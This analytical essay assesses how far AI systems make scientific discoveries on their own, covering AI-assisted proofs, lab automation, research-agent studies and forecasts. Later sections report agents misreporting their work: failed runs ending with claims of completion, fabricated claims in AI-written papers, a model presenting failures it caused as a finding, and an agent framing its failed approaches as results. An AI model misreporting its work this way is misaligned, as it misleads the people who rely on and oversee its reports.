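The comparison should also account for the number of attempts. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on a single attempt at each game and 60.1% when the researchers kept the best of five. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 99% for a harness called Schema. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80%, and kept the higher score for each game. The runs they kept cost $6,447. PRO-LONG with Fable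 5 scored 94.6% on single attempts for $1,500, and 97.4% for $1,750 when the researchers reran some games and kept the better results.

Those results also show how quickly a stronger model can change the conclusion about a harness. Averaging 97.4% over 25 games requires a score of at least 35% on every game, including BP35, on which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero with and without help. BP35 was still expensive, accounting for $298 of PRO-LONG's bill.

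## What would count as scientific discovery by an AI system on its own?

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed goal, so a player who reaches it knows she has won. But scientists often have to decide for themselves what to look for. A discovery counts as autonomous only if the AI system does the essential steps itself, and people disagree about which steps are essential.

### From a puzzle to a planet

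The discovery of Neptune in 1846 shows how a discovery can divide into steps.

- *Choosing the question.* Astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from its predicted path and wondered why.
- *Forming the idea.* Urbain Le Verrier suspected, as several others did, that an unknown planet was pulling on it.
- *Working it out.* He calculated where that planet would have to be.
- *Checking.* Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot and found Neptune within a degree of it.
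- *Recognizing the importance.* A new planet needed no advocate, but many findings do.
- *Explaining.* Le Verrier published his reasoning so that others could follow it.

Le Verrier gets much of the credit for discovering Neptune, although he didn't raise the question that led to it or look through the telescope. So a discoverer doesn't have to do every step, and it would be odd to require that of an AI system.

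In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading mathematical results separately on autonomy (mainly human, collaborative or essentially autonomous) and novelty (from negligible to landmark). Separate grades are useful because a system can do trivial work alone and important work with help. Hexagon, a server where mathematicians post new papers, instead requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

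A result is new if nobody has found it before, which can be hard to establish. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems that Paul Erdős posed, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the answers were already in print.

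A result is significant if it changes what experts believe or what they can do. It helps if they agreed beforehand that such a result would be significant, since almost any finding can sound important in a press release.

Whether a result is the machine's own depends on what people contributed to it. As with a harness, the best test is to remove the contribution and see whether the system still succeeds. Nobody can remove the centuries of mathematics in a model's training data, but human mathematicians depend on that mathematics too. It is more useful to check whether someone working on the problem gave the system an idea it needed.

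### Four results from autumn 2026

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about *n*² steps for 3SUM with *n* numbers and about *n*³ for shortest paths with *n* points. Most experts believed that nobody could lower either exponent. William Gasarch gave his reasons, including that lots of people had tried, in a draft that he published two years later in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

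In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, and the overheads it leaves out would far outweigh that saving. The result matters because many other problems are linked to these two. Computer scientists had worked out how to convert one problem into another, mostly to argue that both were hard, and many of those conversions now give faster methods.

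The paper's first page credits Claude with discovering the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, which relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens with no human input.

Claude's method computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. The full product is an enormous square table, but solving 3SUM requires only a small share of its entries. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole table quickly, and Claude changed it to skip the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and used known conversions to apply it to 3SUM and shortest paths.

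They had tried similar approaches, starting from other formulas, without success. Vassilevska Williams later checked how close people had been. She gave two public Claude models Coppersmith's paper and some notes on the approach that a student of hers had written up by 2023. Each model needed two prompts and roughly an hour to reach the key algorithm. Without the notes, neither could complete even the first stage in three tries. So people already had a good part of the idea, and a public model could have worked out the rest. But the internal model reached the result without the notes, which is strong evidence that the result was largely its own.

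Others soon built on it. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) solves 3SUM without Coppersmith's method and refutes a similar belief about sums of any odd number of terms above three.

On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It shows that the pure theory, without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests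 on. Relying heavily on earlier work doesn't prevent a theorem from being new.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result on how many of the zeros must lie on the line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

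Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof in November after about six weeks of work with Claude. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was already trying to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The decisive idea, which he credits to Claude, was to use a long chain of operations called theta lifts to imitate part of an older proof (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

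Quanta Magazine wrote that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed its human guide. The failed attempt in August supports that view but doesn't prove it. Claude may have improved by the autumn, and Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with a result that OpenAI didn't publish until October 6.

The invariant subspace problem is about rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space is one such rule, and it maps a smaller space, its axis, into itself. The problem asks whether every such rule that stretches lengths by at most a fixed factor must map some smaller space into itself, when the whole space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. In December Anthropic published a counterexample, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*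 (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model, and that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

| Step | 3SUM and shortest paths | Yang–Mills | Riemann | Invariant subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | An employee set a task, and Claude changed the target | People | People | People |
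| Forming the idea | Claude, though people had tried something close | OpenAI's system, using earlier human work | Alpöge and Claude | Claude |
| Working it out | Claude; the two authors then improved it | OpenAI's system | Mostly Claude, by Alpöge's account | Claude |
| Checking | The authors, and software | Software and five experts | Software that volunteers ran | Anthropic's researchers, and software |
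| Recognizing the importance | People, in advance | People, in advance | People, in advance | People, in advance |
| Explaining | The authors, with Claude's help | Not stated | Unfinished | Claude, with researchers' edits |

On Google DeepMind's scale, the Riemann proof was a collaboration, while the results in the first and last columns look essentially autonomous. The importance row is the same for every case because mathematicians had long agreed that these problems mattered. The four results therefore provide very little evidence about whether an AI system can recognize an important finding that nobody was looking for.

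Bylines are a poor guide to whether an AI system made a discovery on its own. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has listed no human authors on its results since May, and that Anthropic has listed Claude. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, calls for all credit to go to people. When users of the proof-checking software Lean confirmed the Riemann proof, they congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude. These choices follow each organization's policy on credit, so forecasters need to read the account of how the work was done.

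### Why mathematics came first

A mathematician can write a proof as code for Lean, whose small core checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the core accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, even if nobody understands why. Alpöge's code runs to 17 million lines without a single comment, yet it took volunteers only about a day to become fully confident in it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

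1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Lean's standard library, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and not a similar one.
4. Several independent programs accept the proof.

People still have to supply the first of these, and it can go wrong. According to Novaknown, about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

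Automatic checking also lets a system fail many times without taking up mathematicians' time. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try, 5,000 independent attempts give it a more than 99% chance of at least one success, and the software discards the failures. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used 10,000 agents that produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. In the interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel calculated that one person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to get through as much.

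Training probably helped as well, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best where a computer can mark the answers.

Physics lacks such a check. In November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford and OpenAI posted a quantum theory of gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes it as unverified and actively contested. Software could confirm that the equations follow from one another, but not that they describe the universe. In much of laboratory science, a single check can take months.

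A proof can also be checked without anyone being able to explain it. Alpöge's prose version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Maier wrote in late November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Luke Sernau and collaborators soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. However, Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide relies on thirteen statements it does not prove outright. If a discovery is meant to help people understand something, this one is only partly finished.

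### "Not a single new connection"

In a 2023 interview, Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why language models, which had memorized so much human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would have noticed something, such as that a treatment for one illness should also work for another. It was a good question, and skeptics repeated it for years.

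Early results were weak. In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, said an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months. GPT-5's supposed solutions to Erdős problems also seemed to support the skeptics.

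Then in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, observed that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

By October Patel's challenge had failed, at least in mathematics. He had asked for recombinations of known facts, and the 3SUM algorithm is one. It joins a method from 1982 to a set of much later conversions between problems, which the experts who knew both had not managed to connect. A skeptic can still argue that the models only recombine what people already knew, and the complaint about credit in the Yang–Mills case gives this argument some support, but such results are what Patel asked for. His example was medical, though, and success in mathematics doesn't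 answer that part of his question.

### Does solving famous problems meet the milestone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the Riemann proof should settle the matter. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected it around 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their forecasts.

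Naming a problem in advance prevents cherry-picking, but Yudkowsky's canary was a very capable AI, not necessarily an independent one. A person contributed more to the idea behind the Riemann proof than to the ideas behind the other three, so it is better evidence of capability than of autonomy.

VentureBeat gives the opposing view, that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. This is a fair description of the Riemann proof. It fits the 3SUM result much less well, since nobody gave Claude a strategy and it abandoned its assigned task. However, Claude's new target was still close to the old one, because an assumption about a problem's difficulty is an obvious thing to attack when checking a construction that depends on it.

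The objection about who chose the problem would also rule out many human discoveries. Doctoral students often work on a question from their supervisor, mathematicians win prizes for solving old problems, and Le Verrier is credited with discovering Neptune although someone else suggested the problem to him.

Inventing a theory is different from proving a statement like the Riemann hypothesis, where the goal is known exactly from the start. Someone inventing a theory has to decide what the concepts are, what the theory should explain and which awkward facts to ignore for now, and no software can check whether she has chosen well. Demis Hassabis was pointing to this difference when he asked whether an AI could have invented Go or arrived at relativity. The four proofs contain original ideas, such as Claude's chain of theta lifts, but each idea served a goal that people had already written down.

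Forecasters should count the milestone as reached if they were waiting for AI to settle an important open question without human ideas, but not if they were waiting for a new and fruitful theory. Of these four results, the one on 3SUM is the first clear case of AI settling such a question. Mathematicians could test whether AI can also start fruitful theories by asking AI systems and people to propose new questions and definitions, removing the names, and having specialists choose which to work on. Five years later, they could count how many proposals from each group had proved fruitful.

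### Relativity from old books

A historical-cutoff test checks more directly whether an AI can invent a theory. Testers train a model only on text from before a certain date, then see whether it can find a theory that people discovered later. For general relativity, a cutoff of 1910 would be closer to Einstein's starting point than the 1700 cutoff Patel suggested, because by 1910 physicists had special relativity and mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces.

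They also knew, but could not explain, that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Le Verrier had noticed this in 1859 and proposed another unseen planet, the idea that had worked for Uranus. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan but never found it, and general relativity explained the shift in 1915. A model that proposed Vulcan would fail the test, even though it would be reasoning as well as a very good astronomer.

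Because the testers know the right answer, they can grade a theory without waiting decades to see whether it holds up, but they can also give the answer away in the prompt. Asking whether gravity might be a kind of geometry, for example, reveals most of the idea. A fairer prompt would list twenty puzzles that physicists faced in 1910, including some that turned out to be measurement errors, and let the model choose among them. Later material can also slip into the training data through a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan.

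Old text is scarce too. To study the past rather than to make discoveries, researchers led from the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on 80 billion tokens of historical text, including one version whose text stops at 1913. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on 500 times as much text. If a model as small as Ranke-4B failed to discover relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was too weak, since a modern model of that size would probably fail too. Synthetic data could make up some of the difference, but only if the model that generated it had not been trained on text about Einstein's work.

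Vassilevska Williams's 3SUM experiment was a small test of the same type. She told the models not to use the internet or her earlier chats, because the solution was already public. They succeeded only when they were given the right approach, which shows how much a hint can matter. Using open problems avoids the risk of a leaked answer, but leaves no known answer to grade a new theory against.

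## How much of scientific research outside mathematics can AI systems do on their own?

Outside mathematics, AI systems usually depend on people to run experiments, because software can check a proof but not whether a treatment for blindness works. They often also depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Drugs, viruses and solar cells

In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, in which a scientist supplies a goal and several agents based on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA that hijack viruses end up in so many species of bacteria. Within two days, its top answer was that the DNA takes tails from many different viruses, which lets it enter different bacteria. Penadés's group had spent years reaching the same conclusion and had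 supporting experiments it hadn't yet published. New Scientist then pointed out that a 2023 paper by the group already contained an important part of the answer. Penadés said the pieces had been published and the system had put them together.

Gary Peltz of Stanford used the same system to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a type of scarring. The system suggested three classes of drugs, and his laboratory tested them on liver tissue grown from human cells. Two of the three reduced the scarring, while two drugs Peltz had picked himself did not. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that the successful drugs were already well known to work against fibrosis.

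The nonprofit FutureHouse went further in May 2025 with Robin, which worked through most of a laboratory project. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris. It chose a way to test this and listed drugs to try. People at FutureHouse ran the experiments, and one drug worked. Robin analyzed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and suggested more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

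FutureHouse confirmed the effect only in cell cultures, which is far from showing that ripasudil helps patients. The drug blocks an enzyme that researchers had already targeted in other eye diseases, so Robin's idea was a sensible but modest extension of existing work.

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Robin's successor, Kosmos, in November 2025. A person supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours reading papers and analyzing the data, but it runs no experiments. Edison reported seven findings. Three matched results that people had already reached but Kosmos had not seen, including one about how humidity during manufacturing affects a type of solar cell. Edison described the other four as new. Specialists checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports and found about 79% accurate overall, but only 58% of those that interpreted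 the results. Edison also warned that Kosmos often pursued patterns that were statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

In some projects, robots carry out the experiments instead of people. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system meant to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. After the system had tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%. The result applied to only one protein, and people still prepared the materials and looked after the equipment.

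An automated laboratory can also be wrong about what it has made. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought that in most cases the software had mistaken a known, disordered compound for a new, ordered one.

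Difficulty reading images could hold AI systems back more in biology than it has in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) ("The last hurdle for AI scientists"), models have to interpret microscope images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. When Kelly and colleagues gave models questions that most people find easy, most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

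### Fifty physics calculations

Theoretical physics is a useful intermediate case because a calculation can have a definite answer even though there is no single right choice of what to calculate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Most are variations on recent papers. One, for example, required the solver to find a calculation about black holes in five dimensions, adapt it to four, and write a program to solve the resulting equations. This took a coauthor of the original paper about a day.

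The researchers gave five AI agents the problems without hints and checked their final numerical answers. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for an average of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open-weight models 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The one problem that no agent solved gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it.

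Without web access, Astra still solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas that a person would have to look up, so the models must have memorized a good deal of the research literature. The test ran each agent only once. Some experts had also used AI tools on their own problems, so some answers may have leaked, but leaks can't easily explain the cases in which Astra was right and the expert's answer was wrong.

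Chandra and colleagues do not conclude that Astra can do a physicist's job. Calculation comes late in the work, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at this and propose new problems about boring details, though the researchers say they can't quantify these impressions. The weakness isn't universal, since an internal Claude model successfully changed direction when it found the 3SUM algorithm.

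They also wrote in October that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. That may already be out of date, since Mowshowitz (2026) reported in November, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the field.

### Six days with a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent research questions with no definite answer to aim for. The questions came from two unpublished papers, whose findings the agent could not look up, that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for spreadsheet-like data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions,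 and they graded the agent's work.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning, separate credits for running experiments, and full web access. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for clearer writing, but gave no scientific help.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the colleagues surveyed beforehand had thought this would be beyond the agents. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. Even so, the authors gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") out of 6.

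The agents went wrong after their first setbacks. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, and spent the rest of the project arguing that its failures were a finding. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. Over 15 rounds, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

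GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question with a different harness, but it used up its budget in just over two days rather than underspending.

The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Most importantly, no human researchers attempted the questions in six days with the same budget, so the scores show that the papers were bad, but not how much worse they were than what a good doctoral student could have produced in a week. Both models are also now slightly out of date.

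Kirgis and colleagues saw no attempt to misrepresent results in the final papers, but other tests have found worse behavior. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had passed review. It also reports that 641 of 849 failed runs in Claude Code, using ten models, ended with a message saying the work was complete. A scientist who left such a system alone for a month would have to check everything it did.

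### Which ideas are worth pursuing?

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgment about which problems and experiments are worth their time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures one part of it by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs they felt strongly about.

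The researchers estimate that an experienced person would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August, agreed 60% of the time. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and found that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% is hard to distinguish from chance, so the difference between Fable 5 and the newer models may be noise. But the rerun provides no evidence that models were catching up with people.

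This test is scored against the preferences of experienced researchers, who could be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader of *TASTE* also objected on LessWrong that the people had apparently spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done very little reasoning and could not search the web. Both models and people might do better with an afternoon for each pair.

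Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judged AI research proposals against later publications instead of relying on opinions. They gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. This method has a flaw too, since a good idea that nobody else had in 2026 would count as a miss.

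The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, from graphic design to planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures, which it had caused, as a key finding about what the models could do.

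In the November round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

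Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, and that somebody still has to find and fix the ones it misses, so an average of 82% doesn't mean that the model can do 82% of a researcher's job. For an employer, though, progress can be sudden. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

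### Where AI agents beat the experts

AI agents have done much better at research when they can measure whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each kind of misbehavior had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

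This result is compatible with the one from TASTE, which concerned the same field and came out in the same month. A system with poor judgment about proposals can still find a good one if it can test many of them and rank them by a numerical score. In TASTE, the model had to choose between proposals without testing any of them.

In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) does find good judgment of a more limited kind. The test has eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Better judgment should mean reaching a given score with fewer experiments, so Sherburn measures how much compute the experiments use. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty in the compute figure is large,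 with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

By that measure, the best models' judgment has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by their final scores, it has doubled only about every 15 months and has not sped up, so a forecast based on the faster trend depends on the choice of measure.

Results in political science are similarly split. In Hall and Myers (2026), *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

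### A fixed target or an open question

Charlie O'Neill of Baseten offered an explanation for results like these in his September conversation with Patel. According to Zhang's summary, O'Neill distinguishes research where people have clearly specified an objective that a system can keep optimizing from the open-ended science behind major changes of direction, where nobody can specify the objective in advance.

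His example is the choice to train language models to predict the next word. This goal now looks obvious, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that people there once expected it to fail. They thought the parts of text that require intelligence account for so little of the prediction error that noise would obscure them. DeepMind was then pursuing intelligence through games. An automated researcher told to improve game scores would probably have got better at games, and its scores would have given it no reason to switch to text.

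O'Neill therefore doubts that current methods will discover their own replacement if one is needed. In Patel's transcript, he says it depends on how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Beren Millidge described the same requirement as a loop in which an AI repeatedly sets a goal, works towards it, judges the result and sets a new goal, without going off course.

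The table tests the distinction against the evidence.

| Work | Who chose the question | How anyone could tell it had succeeded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | People | A known numerical answer | 49 of 50 correct |
| Alignment failures | People | A score for each failure | Agents beat 28 researchers' ideas |
| TasteVal | People | A score for each problem | Best model beat the experts |
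| GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory | People | Cost of making the protein | 40% lower |
| Six-day projects | People | Expert judgment | Both papers rejected |
| Epoch's own tasks | People | The standard for employees | No model passed |
| Political science, choosing questions | Models | Judgment | Mostly no better than a leading scholar's questions |

The pattern fits O'Neill's distinction well. It also shows that choosing the question isn't the only difficulty, because the six-day agents failed at questions people had chosen for them. They lacked a numerical score they could have used to detect that they were going wrong.

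The studies of political science complicate this, because the newest models are good at designing studies even though no score measures whether a study is well designed. The early hypotheses from the six-day agents and from Robin were also sensible. Models seem able to propose what a well-read expert would propose, whether or not anyone can measure its quality. They do badly when an experiment gives a disappointing result and they have to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. This is a narrower weakness than being unable to do open-ended science, and developers may find it easier to fix.

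The studies also tested different models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rejected papers, while the newer Opus 5.5 beat the experts in TasteVal. The difference between model generations could explain some of the apparent gap between measurable and open-ended work. It can't explain all of it, because Epoch tested the latest models in November and they still fell short.

O'Neill's examples of open-ended science are also extreme. Very few human researchers ever do anything like choosing next-word prediction, and most science doesn't require it. An AI system could do the work of a competent laboratory for years without starting a new paradigm. But someone still has to choose every target for the automated systems. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls tasks with a score "number-go-up tasks" and says that automating them would free people to decide which numbers matter. O'Neill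 and Schulman disagree about how much this division of labor would speed up research. Schulman expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. O'Neill expects this to take five to ten years, because he thinks the limit is his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment.

### A milestone for empirical science

A fair test would have to include the parts of research that these studies leave to people. Suppose a funder chooses a broad field, such as eye disease, and gives ten AI systems and ten small teams of scientists the same budget and six months. All twenty can use the same laboratory, where technicians or robots follow written instructions and offer no scientific advice.

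1. The system picks its own question within the field and explains why the answer would matter.
2. Nobody gives it scientific direction for the six months. People may refuse an unsafe experiment, and they record every time they step in.
3. It states what it expects to find before each important experiment.
4. Two independent laboratories repeat the main experiment and get the same result.
5. Specialists who don't know which teams were human judge whether each result is new and worth following up.
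6. The funder publishes all 20 outcomes, including the failures.

The AI systems reach the milestone if they produce at least as many results that pass steps 4 and 5 as the human teams do. Publishing everything matters because an AI system can produce papers cheaply, and a developer who showed only the best of a thousand could make almost any system look good. Independent replication guards against mistakes like A-Lab's. The human teams provide a baseline, since many good scientists would also have no results after six months.

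Software can already satisfy some of these conditions for research that needs only a computer. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person approves the instructions and supplies access to the models, and the agents do the rest. One of them re-runs the finished study and checks that the plans came before the results. The person also rules on requests for permission, but the agents made none in the evaluation runs.

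Among the laboratory cases, Robin comes closest.

| Condition | Robin, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chooses the question | Partly: people chose the disease, and Robin chose the approach, the test and the drugs |
| Works without direction | For the ideas and analysis, in a project of about two and a half months in which people did the laboratory work between its steps |
| Predicts results in advance | It proposed drugs before anyone tested them |
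| Independent replication | None in FutureHouse's report |
| Blind comparison with people | None |
| Every attempt published | One project, with no success rate |

GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory relied less on people for physical work because robots carried out the experiments, but people had set the goal and the measure of success. AI co-scientist produced the result with the best supporting evidence because Penadés's group had already confirmed it, but that also meant the finding was not new to the people who asked.

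Two of the missing conditions would be cheap to meet. FutureHouse or anyone else could give such a system a list of 50 diseases instead of one, and pay two outside laboratories to try to replicate its findings. Measuring a success rate would cost more because it requires running the whole project many times, but forecasters would learn far more from it than from another single success.

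## Can AI become transformative without the missing capabilities?

An AI system that can't learn a video editor's job might still be able to do AI research, and that research might produce a system able to learn the job. Patel called a similar idea "super implausible" in December 2025. Eleven months later, it was his main reason for expecting superintelligence by 2030, though he still thought models learned poorly on the job.

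### From a narrow researcher to a general expert

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, he expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field. His argument has five steps:

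1. AI systems can now solve very hard problems if there is a reliable way to check the answers.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems, because a lab can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model smarter.
3. AI systems will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers.
4. Automated research will then fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
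5. This progress will include the abilities that models still lack, such as learning on the job, and AI will go on to overtake people at everything.

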